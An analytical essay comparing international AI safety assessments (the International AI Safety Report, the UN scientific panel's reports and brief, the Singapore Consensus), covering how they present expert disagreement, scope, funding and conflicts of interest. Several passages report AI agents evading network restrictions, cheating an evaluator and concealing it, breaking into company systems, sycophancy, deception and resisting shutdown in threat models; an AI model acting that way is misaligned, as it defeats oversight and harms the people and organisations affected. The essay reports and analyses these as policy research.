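| Edition | Pace of progress | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Experts variously expect slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress. Some think a slowdown is by far the most likely. | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even if they are clearly causing harm. Some experts find this implausible, some find it likely, and some see a low-likelihood risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe. |
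| January 2025 | In the coming months and years, progress could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". | One or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The same three groups appear, but the third now sees a "modest-likelihood" risk. |
| February 2026 | By 2030, progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. Current trends are consistent with continued improvement. | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. |

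The range covers almost every possible pace of progress, so it can hardly be wrong, but it gives governments little help in deciding how soon to prepare. The 2026 wording is somewhat more useful because it includes an end date and the outcome that current trends suggest.

On loss of control, the change from "low" to "modest" might mean that the experts in the third group had become more worried, or it might only be a change of wording. Unlike the IPCC's likelihood terms, these words have no numbers attached, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

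The definition also changed between 2024 and 2025, which could matter more than the adjective. Suppose a single AI system copies itself onto computers around the world and nobody can remove it, but it does little damage. This meets the 2025 definition, which requires only one system outside anyone's control. It might not meet the 2024 definition, because one could argue that society can still constrain AI well enough. An expert who had learned nothing new might therefore give a higher probability in 2025 than in 2024. The interim report acknowledged that such cases need not be disastrous, noting that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

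The International AI Safety Report concluded in all three editions that the AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of control. The 2024 edition called the risk from existing systems negligible. The 2025 edition reported "modest" further advances in capabilities that a loss of control would probably require, including programming, gaining unauthorised access to computers and finding ways to evade human oversight. By 2026, models recognised tests more often, and that year's edition warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If so, the finding that current systems lack these capabilities is less certain than it was in 2024, because it depends partly on such tests.

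The report's wording changed much more for risks that people could observe or test for. The 2024 report found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. In 2026 a press release from the report's Office of the Chair, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), listed criminals' active use of AI in cyberattacks among the main findings and noted that an AI agent had placed in the top 5 per cent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition. On biological weapons, the 2024 report found "no strong evidence" of a risk from current systems. The 2026 report said that several companies had added safeguards to new models. Those companies' own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Experts who had disagreed about these risks in 2024 therefore had new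 facts to argue about by 2026, while the new evidence on loss of control was mainly signs of what AI systems might become able to do.

### What the authors write when they cannot give one answer

The International AI Safety Report presents disagreement most simply by describing camps, as in "some experts believe" and "others believe". The text does not name the members of each camp, though the numbered references usually lead to papers by some of them. A few members are well known to people who follow AI. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser to the last two editions, have warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them for their work on neural networks, has called such concerns "complete B.S."

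The interim report did not indicate how many experts held each of the three views on loss of control. Because each view got one clause, the three groups look equally large, even if they represent 90, 8 and 2 per cent of the field. The report did indicate the balance of opinion on automation. It said that many economists expected new jobs to offset the losses, and that economists considered a dramatic fall in the demand for labour a relatively fringe scenario. For loss of control, the closest it came to a count was mentioning that several hundred AI researchers had signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It noted that the statement did not mention loss of control, and that scientists' opinions cannot replace research.

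The interim report traces disagreements about risk to different expectations about the pace of AI progress and society's response. It explains that experts expect different rates of progress because they interpret past progress differently. AI models had improved steadily on benchmarks, which are standardised tests, as companies trained them with more computing power and data, a strategy known as scaling. Some researchers thought the models had gained real understanding and reasoning ability, and that more scaling and perhaps a few moderate innovations could bring them to roughly human level on most cognitive tasks. Others thought the models fundamentally lacked something that scaling would not provide, such as causal reasoning, common sense or a flexible internal model of the world. They expected human-level AI to require conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and could take many years.

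This explanation links the disagreements. Someone who thinks scaling will soon produce capable AI agents expects less time to find safeguards, and so has more reason to worry about loss of control. The explanation also suggests what evidence might bring the camps closer, such as whether larger models acquire the abilities that sceptics say they lack. The report added that the two views were not necessarily incompatible, since models could be weak at reasoning and still be improving.

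The interim report treats the arguments about loss of control similarly, showing which steps each side would dispute. Some mathematical models of idealised agents show that, for many possible goals, a sufficiently good planner would gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach its goal. But most of this work assumes that the agent's goal is chosen at random, whereas developers have considerable influence over what their systems learn to pursue. Among real systems, chatbots had learned to adjust their stated opinions to match those of their users, which earned them better feedback, and a few AI systems had learned to deceive others without being told to. However, some newer and more capable models were easier to control than older ones because of better training. The report concluded that it was unclear whether more advanced systems would be easier or harder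 to control, and that there was no agreed method for estimating the likelihood of losing control.

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report added "evidence gaps", which describe what nobody knows yet about a risk. For example, the report stated in its section on market concentration that researchers had no established way to model what would happen if hospitals, banks and other organisations all relied on the same AI model and it failed. People who disagree about how dangerous this is can still agree that the method is missing. The report also listed questions that researchers broadly agreed would be helpful to answer, such as how AI models work internally and what level of risk should trigger countermeasures. It is easier for researchers to agree on such questions than on the answers.

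The 2026 International AI Safety Report drew on OECD scenarios in which AI progress up to 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It also used forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects probability estimates from experts and practised forecasters. If progress continued at its current pace, by 2030 AI systems would complete well-defined software projects that take engineers several days. If AI began to speed up AI research, AI systems might match or exceed people in most respects.

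A scenario lets a ministry prepare for a possible future before anyone has agreed how likely it is, as the IPCC's storyline did for Antarctic ice. But some of the 2026 scenarios may already be less plausible than they were in February. A scenario in which the strongest models take until 2030 to manage projects of several days now seems to assume rather slow progress, given what those models could do by December.

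### The narrower scope of 2026

The second International AI Safety Report covers only what it calls "emerging risks", those at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, and no longer has separate sections on market concentration or the AI gap between rich and poor countries. These six subjects took up 38 of the 96 pages on risks in the 2025 edition.

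Bengio and colleagues cited wide consultation, the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit to emphasise particular risks at the frontier. They added that careful analysis is especially valuable when uncertainty is as high as it is for these risks. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

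The same declaration also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so it does not by itself justify leaving them out. Seoighe had asked for more attention to such matters in 2024. In the interim report, Bengio promised a fuller treatment of the environment and the unequal distribution of AI's benefits, and the 2025 edition contained one. The 2026 report left the environment outside its scope and no longer had a section on unequal distribution. In a foreword welcoming the 2026 report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and that fair access to data and computing power is essential. His priorities are wider than the report's scope.

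Another, more practical objection to dropping biased decisions and privacy violations from the report is that they are among the best-documented harms of AI, while experts disagree most about the frontier risks. The change therefore removed many of the findings that the report could have stated with confidence. On the other hand, evidence about biased AI is easier to find elsewhere, and a team that has to produce a new edition every year cannot examine everything closely. The report also still covers scams, fake intimate images and job losses, not just catastrophes, and it has a new section on risks to human autonomy.

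### The American absence

Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce was the United States' nominee on the panel for the first two editions. In July 2025, the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice still included an American, Abby Warren, a lawyer from the same department. The second key update, that November, referred to 30 countries. In February 2026, the abstract of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) referred to 29, and the list of nominating countries did not include the United States.

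Bengio confirmed that the US government commented on earlier versions of the report but declined to sign the final one. Neither he nor the Department of Commerce explained why. The refusal came within weeks of the US withdrawal from the IPCC, so a general retreat from international organisations is a likely reason, though an objection to the content is also possible.

Twenty-nine countries and three international organisations nominated the panel. The International AI Safety Report combines them as "over 30 countries and international organisations", but BISI's analysis counts more than 30 countries in addition to the three organisations.

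Because the report needs no government's consent, the United States could leave without delaying or changing it. Many of the writers work at American universities, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed the draft. But the departure will hurt the report's reception, because panel members are supposed to promote its findings in their own countries, and the country where most of the leading AI companies are based no longer has a member. The American government also did not record any objections, as it did for the 2008 agricultural assessment, so readers cannot tell whether it rejected any part of the report.

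### Keeping up with the technology

Writing on the first full report ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI published early results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any previous model on some of the hardest tests of programming and of abstract and scientific reasoning. As a result, the report's account of AI capabilities was out of date before it appeared in January.

Bengio left the chapters unchanged but added a two-page chair's note at the front. In the summary, he added footnotes referring readers to the note wherever o3's results affected a statement, such as those on future progress. He wrote in the note that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. He considered the results evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. They suggested that models could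 overcome some of their limits by using more computing power on each problem, a method called inference scaling. He also cited R1, a model released that January by the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that this method was getting cheaper. But nobody outside OpenAI knew yet how well o3 would do in real use, and he wrote that the available information could neither confirm nor rule out major new risks.

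The chair can publish such a note because he controls the text. Under line-by-line approval, governments would have had to meet again. However, readers got only Bengio's interpretation of test results that a company had published about its own product. He made this fairly clear by writing in the first person and admitting that he had misjudged the test.

A year between editions was too long, so the authors published two key updates. The first, *Capabilities and Risk Implications*, appeared on 15 October 2025, according to an encyclopaedia article on the *International AI Safety Report*. The second, which the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025) dates to 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. Splitting the subject allowed the authors to report on the parts that had changed without revising the whole report.

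Even in a current report, the picture of AI capabilities depends on what is measured. The second edition's figure of half an hour for programming tasks refers to what AI agents could do reliably. The chair's office announced in a press release on the day of publication that leading systems could now complete some tasks that take multiple hours. Both statements can be true, because the second does not require reliability, but a minister who read only the press release would have thought AI several times more capable than a minister who read only the report.

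### Is the report balanced?

The negative tone Seoighe complains about comes partly from the assignment. Governments asked for a report on safety, and each edition states that it does not assess AI's benefits comprehensively. The 2025 edition adds that sound policy requires considering the benefits too. This answers the charge of bias, but a government that has a long international report on the risks and nothing comparable on the benefits may still give the risks more weight than it otherwise would.

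Another worry is that speculative dangers might crowd out real ones. Loss of control took up about 11 per cent of the pages on risks in the interim report (three of 27), 10 per cent in the 2025 report and 15 per cent in the 2026 report. The share rose in 2026 because the report cut other subjects, while the section on loss of control became slightly shorter. These shares do not seem excessive for a risk that some experts consider likely and nearly all would consider grave.

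The chair's own views are a more serious concern, given his powers. In Transformer's interview about the second edition, *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, and that it was now up to policymakers to act. He went further in September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, saying that AI agents from leading companies had recently escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and had launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own. He also spoke of an unprecedented threat. He founded and leads LawZero, a non-profit organisation that aims to develop safer AI. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether someone with these commitments should decide how an official assessment describes the same threat.

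The published text is the best evidence on this point, and it is much more reserved than the speech. It gives equal prominence to the views that loss of control is implausible and that it is likely, and it sets out weaknesses in the arguments for worrying about it. If Bengio used his powers to impose his opinion, he had very little success. He could have influenced the report in less visible ways, such as through his choice of writers or the decision to concentrate on frontier risks. But the writers of the last two editions include Sayash Kapoor, who has argued, together with Narayanan, that AI is better understood as a normal technology than as a potential superintelligence.

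People who share Bengio's worries could make the opposite complaint, that a report that always gives sceptics equal space makes the danger look more doubtful than it is. Even with complaints from both sides, the report could still be wrong in either direction. Judging which complaint is closer to the truth requires knowing how many experts hold each view and how good their reasons are. The International AI Safety Report gives a good deal of information about the reasons but almost none about how many experts hold each view.

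The companies' influence has also grown. For the interim report, Bengio excluded private-sector input to avoid conflicts of interest. He then invited companies to submit evidence, since they do much of the research on AI risks, and from the first full report onwards their staff reviewed drafts. The 2025 reviewers included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company Zhipu. In 2026, OpenAI was added and Zhipu was no longer listed. The report's writers decide which of the reviewers' comments to accept. In the reference lists of the first two editions, an asterisk marks works published by AI companies and preprints with at least half their authors at such companies. Readers can therefore see which claims rest on the companies' research, but they still cannot check the data behind it.

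## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. The panel published a preliminary report that July. Its findings do not need government approval, and neither do those of the International AI Safety Report. The International AI Safety Report has a chair who can settle disputes over the text, but the UN panel did not explain in its preliminary report how it handles disagreements among its members.

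### Resolution 79/325

An advisory body that the UN Secretary-General convened in 2023 proposed the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus, meaning that no country asked for a vote. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments meet researchers, companies and campaign groups. According to its *FAQ*, the panel presents a report to the Dialogue every year and may issue shorter "thematic briefs" on subjects it chooses. It does not prescribe policies and has no power to make or enforce rules.

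More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for members in autumn 2025. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, taking account of expertise, region, sex and governments' nominations, and the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029 (Minkara, 2026). The United States had let the resolution creating the panel pass six months earlier, but it voted against the appointments and called the panel an overreach by the UN (Euronews, 2026).

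Americans sit on the panel despite the American vote because members serve as individuals. There are at most two members from any country, and the United States, China and Germany each have two. The International AI Safety Report's advisory panel, by contrast, lost its American member when the US government stopped taking part.

The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI, so the panel does not cover autonomous weapons or military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. This boundary is hard to draw for cyberattacks, because a criminal gang and an army can use the same model to find a flaw in a power station's software.

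Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. Oweke, who negotiated for developing countries, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that they wanted some say in the panel's administration and a larger part in nominating its members. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep the panel independent of big technology companies, but four of its 40 members have their main jobs at American ones. Governments also preferred not to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, because UN bodies compete for mandates and money, but that office now coordinates it.

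Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that does not explain how the panel should set its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, member governments decide such rules together. Oweke writes that on the UN panel, two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs are responsible for them. In March 2026, the panel's members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

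### The Oxford and Carnegie designs

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a comment on an early draft of the resolution, proposed organising the panel differently, as an expert committee with two advisory councils. One council would have included large and small AI developers and firms that deploy AI, to report on new risks and trends, and the other would have represented civil society. Each working group could also have included up to three experts with ties to industry.

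The UN's panel can set up working groups and consult outsiders informally. Its members from industry are full members, however, so they help decide what the panel writes about their employers' products. An advisory council would have let companies provide information without giving them a say in the panel's writing. But the council would have represented the companies, while a researcher who serves as an individual is at least free to contradict them.

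In 2024, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford argued for two assessments: a broad one led by the UN, which many governments would regard as legitimate, and a separate one in which independent scientists would study the risks of advanced AI in depth. This is roughly what exists now. Two assessments are most useful if each can correct the other, but Bengio leads both, and the UN panel cites the second International AI Safety Report half a dozen times. When both documents describe the same "evidence dilemma", their agreement is therefore weaker support than two groups reaching the same conclusion separately.

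### Three months of work

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is 58 pages long and covers seven subjects, from the science of AI to its effects on children. The panel produced it in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. It came out on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva.

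The panel does not describe any outside review of its report, which it presents as a basis for wider consultation with external experts. A review like the IPCC's would probably have caught some errors. The summary states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new "compared to 1945", but according to the chapter on the economy, the figure is for the United States and the comparison is with 1940. The panel also reports that monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from 20 or 30 to 423. It calls this a surge of 1,000 per cent, but the increase is at least 1,300 per cent. Neither error changes an argument, but a ministry that quotes the summary will repeat the first one.

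### "Broad consensus"

At the front of the report, the panel claims "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". It then describes the agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

This formula has practical advantages. Forty people who mostly meet online could hardly have negotiated every sentence in three months, and no member can hold up the report by objecting to a single sentence. Members who doubt parts of the report can still honestly put their names to it. But readers cannot tell from the formula how much support any particular finding has.

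Suppose a report contains 100 findings and each of the 40 members rejects five. If the 200 rejections are spread evenly, every finding has the support of 38 members. If they all fall on the same ten findings, half the panel rejects each of those ten. Every member agrees with 95 per cent of the report in both cases, so "broad consensus" would accurately describe either. Readers would want to know about the second case, particularly if the ten findings concerned the gravest risks.

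Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel has a mandate to document disagreement as well as agreement but presents a "smoothed" version. They find no explanation of how the panel decides on content when there is no consensus. They want it to publish the threshold it uses, its treatment of minority positions, summaries of its meetings and its responses to expert feedback. The panel does not use calibrated language like the IPCC's, and they recommend that it do so. Virginia Dignum supported the panel's creation and served on the advisory body that proposed it.

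The charge of smoothing over disagreement fits some chapters better than others. The panel writes that the risk of losing control of AI systems "grows significantly" as they gain more agency, but it does not mention the experts who find this scenario implausible. The first two editions of the International AI Safety Report presented both views. The UN panel does report disagreement about deepfakes and elections, noting that some experts see AI-enabled interference in recent cases and others contest this. It is also quite open about disagreement among economists.

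Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of about ten. The panel cites one estimate that AI will add less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years, and others that it will raise output by 5 to 7 per cent over the same period. It also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, in which most of the variation remained when participants were asked to assume the same rate of AI progress. They disagreed more about how AI would affect the economy than about how capable it would become. This finding is more useful to a finance ministry than a range of forecasts alone, because it shows which assumption to examine.

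### What the panel could not conclude

Near the end of the report, the panel gives examples of matters on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions":

- whether productivity gains in individual tasks will add up to gains for the whole economy
- the overall effect of AI on jobs
- how far AI makes it easier for non-state groups to cause harm with chemical and biological technologies
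- the environmental cost of AI, for which there are no standard measurements
- the full effects of the supply chain, from mining to discarded hardware
- how well existing ways of governing AI work in practice
- how AI's effects on individuals translate into effects on society

People who disagree about the answers can still agree that the evidence is missing, and research funders can use the list as a starting point. But the panel does not distinguish a lack of data from disagreement between experts who have the same data. Measurements are clearly missing for the environment, while researchers have good data on jobs but interpret them differently.

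The list does not include loss of control, although the panel acknowledged in September that nobody had a reliable estimate of how likely the worst outcomes were. A reader could infer from the omission that the panel was more confident about loss of control than about the effect of AI on jobs.

### Young Americans and Danish workers

The panel relies on two studies for its account of jobs. In the American study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to follow employment in occupations that AI could affect. The panel reports that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations declined by roughly 15 per cent relative to that of less exposed workers. This does not mean that 15 per cent of them lost their jobs. In the Danish study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of chatbot use with official records and found almost no effect on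 employment, hours or wages.

The panel treats the contrast as evidence that "the same technology can produce different outcomes in different institutional environments". That could be true, since Denmark has strong unions and generous support for people between jobs, and American employers can dismiss staff more easily. But the studies also made different comparisons and covered different workers. The American result is about people at the start of their careers, while the Danish one covers workers of all ages.

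Both results could hold in a single country. Suppose one in ten workers in an exposed occupation is under 26, and employment among them falls by 15 per cent. Total employment in the occupation falls by only 1.5 per cent, and if firms also employ 1.7 per cent more older workers, the total does not change. A study of the whole occupation would then find no effect, although one limited to the youngest workers would find a large effect.

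Researchers would have to apply the same method to the same age group in Denmark and the United States to find out whether institutions matter. The panel's more cautious statement at the end of the report, that current research does not allow a clear conclusion, is therefore easier to defend than its earlier inference. The panel also warns that most studies cover rich countries, large firms and formal employment, whereas two-thirds of the world's workers live elsewhere. Even a perfect comparison of the two countries would not show a labour ministry in Kenya what to expect there.

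The chapter on the economy is also ambiguous about what one of its figures measures. In the text, the panel gives 1.2 per cent a year as the survey's median forecast of AI's contribution to American productivity growth by 2030. In a footnote, it gives the same figure as the forecast for productivity growth from all sources. If the footnote is right, the economists expected AI to contribute much less.

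### Relying on the developers

The panel warns that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. It writes that without the kind of independent testing required for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel's account of AI capabilities rests heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. They want the panel to explain how it corrects for this.

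Their examples are benchmark scores and the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. These are not the clearest examples, because the estimate comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator, and many of the scores come from Epoch AI, a research group. However, OpenAI commissioned one of the tests, FrontierMath.

The panel's two-page account of hacking by AI is a better example. It describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in widely used video software. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, traces the claims about Mythos to two pages by Anthropic and one by Mozilla, which makes Firefox and took part in Anthropic's programme. The panel's reference list confirms these sources.

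The developers' reports may well be accurate, since anyone can check that a flaw in public software existed, and Mozilla knows how many bugs it fixed. Selection is the bigger problem, because companies describe their successes but seldom their failed attempts or the time their staff spent sorting real flaws from false alarms. An available outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real increase in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Most of the panel's account is about finding flaws.

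The panel had only summaries that AI companies had written for the public, whereas European regulators who relied on manufacturers' studies of glyphosate had the full reports. The panel could easily mark company research in its reference list, as the International AI Safety Report did in its first two editions.

### Who acts in the definition of AI

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, thinks the trouble starts with the panel's definition of AI. He compares it with three earlier definitions, two by the OECD and one from the European Union's AI Act:

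| Definition | Objectives | Design |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | systems are "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| UN panel, 2026 | not mentioned | not mentioned; systems "perceive, learn and act" |

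Salvaggio argues that this wording hides the people who build and sell AI. The panel writes, for instance, that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. In his view, companies trained the models on human feedback that rewarded flattery, and executives released them anyway. He fears that countries without their own AI researchers will copy the panel's definition into their policies and lose sight of who is accountable.

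The table shows that the OECD had dropped the reference to human-defined objectives three years earlier, so the change did not begin with the panel. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel also calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable" elsewhere in the report and names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. But he is right that a definition reaches more people than a remark on page 38.

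The underlying disagreement is conceptual. A company can choose a training method without choosing every behavior the model learns from it. An engineer who wants to remove a behavior needs to know how training produced it, and a court needs to know who released the product and what they knew. The panel could describe both, as plane crash investigators do when they report on the broken part and on the airline that skipped an inspection.

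The Manushya Foundation goes further and objects to the attempt at neutrality itself, calling the report a "citation collage" and its approach "purely hands-off". This is an objection to the panel's mandate, which bars it from prescribing policy. The panel may not have kept strictly to that rule, since it writes that AI agents are a change that "demands action" and describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for talks between governments, developers and scientists. Because the panel has a UN secretariat, it is not well placed to judge that option.

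### Donors and members' interests

The panel names as its donors the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the founder of eBay. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel does not state the amounts or conditions of this support, or separate money from in-kind support. The panel also publishes no declarations of individual members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. They propose pooled funding, so that no donor's money pays for a particular report, and a standing committee that could exclude members from work in which they have an interest.

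Other scientific bodies differ in how they handle their experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, while an IPCC committee reviews them in confidence. The UN panel requires its members to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. As long as those disclosures stay private, outsiders cannot judge whether they are complete or what anyone did about them.

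In September 2026, the British newspaper Byline Times published Ahmed's investigation *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (2026). Ahmed reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts".

A tie to a company's funder does not show that a finding is wrong, or even in which direction it might be biased. Someone with a stake in an AI company might play down the dangers of its products, but might also have reason to exaggerate them, since according to Salvaggio, warnings about terrifyingly powerful systems work as free advertising. Readers therefore cannot detect such a bias by checking whether the panel sounds worried. Public declarations would at least show which members had an interest in which passages.

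The secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work, and the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The staff who help draft the text answer to the panel on its content, and to the United Nations University only for administrative purposes. These rules largely settle whether governments filter the reports, which Tucker and colleagues had called unclear. Governments can still influence the choice of subjects, because the panel has offered to take on new tasks that member states set.

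### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. The brief examines what happened between May and July, when OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

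This time the panel used disclosures by both the developer and the company that was the victim, as well as an independent investigation by METR. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations, but it reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity. The panel plans to replace the brief with updated versions and keep the old ones online, so readers can see what changed.

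The brief is also more open about disagreement than the July report. The panel writes that some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation plausible while others dismiss them as highly unlikely, and that there is "no reliable estimate" of their likelihood. It does not say how many experts hold each view.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot dependably steer, restrain or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The International AI Safety Report also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. In this incident, people did stop the agents, so it was not a loss of control in the stricter sense, but for a time nobody was reliably constraining them, so it might count under the panel's definition. The two assessments,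 both led by the same scientist, could therefore classify the incident differently while agreeing on the facts.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute the framing and argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, since it gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak or unenforced. They also criticise the panel for writing that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of the group. The panel had explained that words like "seek" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, but they think "willingly" goes beyond this. They would rather hold the company liable, which requires no view on whether AI might one day cause a catastrophe.

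The two sides agree more than the article's title suggests. The panel's press release describes neglected basic cybersecurity as the "immediate lesson" of the incident, and the brief discusses liability, though it stresses how hard it is to prove causation and decide what counts as reasonable care. They still disagree about whether poor security fully explains the incident, or whether current training methods also lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Researchers could test part of this by training agents the same way, then giving them a secure environment and an honest way to complete the task. If the agents still looked for ways around the rules, poor security would not be a sufficient explanation.

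The brief did not answer the earlier questions about procedure. In October Tucker and colleagues still listed the panel's opacity among their main concerns.

### Scores that dated within months

The panel opened its account of the evidence with benchmark scores. The best models correctly answered 45 per cent of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many disciplines, up from 8 per cent 16 months earlier. They scored 88 per cent on the mathematics test FrontierMath and about 95 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning at PhD level.

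In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam. This figure is not strictly comparable with the panel's. Anthropic tested its own model and let it use tools, while the panel took its figure from a leaderboard run by Scale AI, one of the test's makers, and did not mention whether the models had tools. These differences in testing could explain some of the 29-point gap. However, an independent test also produced a higher score than the panel's figure. In October, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic ranks below Fable, correctly answered 68 per cent of a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam.

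Models had reached 94 per cent on FrontierMath by September, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). An increase from 88 to 94 per cent halves the share of problems the models fail to solve. The panel's figure covers the first three of the test's four levels of difficulty, and Todd's may not cover exactly the same problems. GPQA Diamond can hardly register further progress because the models already answer almost everything correctly. The panel had warned that such tests cannot distinguish a very capable model from an even better one.

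Other parts of the report should last longer. The panel found that AI models serve only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages well, and that the United States has three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI clusters. Both findings will probably still be roughly right in a year. A government that reads the report in December can use those chapters but should look up current AI capabilities elsewhere.

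The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York that May. The panel will have ten months to prepare the report instead of three, enough time for outside experts to review a draft.

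## The Singapore Consensus: agreeing on research priorities instead of risks

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel both list open questions, because people who disagree about a danger can often agree that someone should study it. The Singapore Consensus applies this idea throughout, setting out technical research that could make general-purpose AI safer or show how dangerous it is. The first edition came out in May 2025 and the second in July 2026.

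### Who took part and what their names mean

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency, organised the first meeting on 26 April 2025. SCAI had announced 50 participants in *International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety*, but more than 100 came, from 11 countries. Attendance was probably higher because some 8,500 people were in Singapore for a research conference, which the minister for digital development mentioned in her welcome (Teo (2025), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*).

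Singapore has a commercial reason to host the meetings. At the second, in May 2026, the same minister said that Singapore cannot outspend the largest investors in AI and wants to attract companies by being a trusted place to use it (Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). Both editions accordingly present safety research as a way to help people "embrace AI with confidence", which suits both companies and campaigners.

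The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) began as a draft by a planning committee of eight. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns about AI risk. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report and 13 other research agendas, some of them by AI companies. It sent the draft to all participants and revised it several times after written comments and discussion at the meeting.

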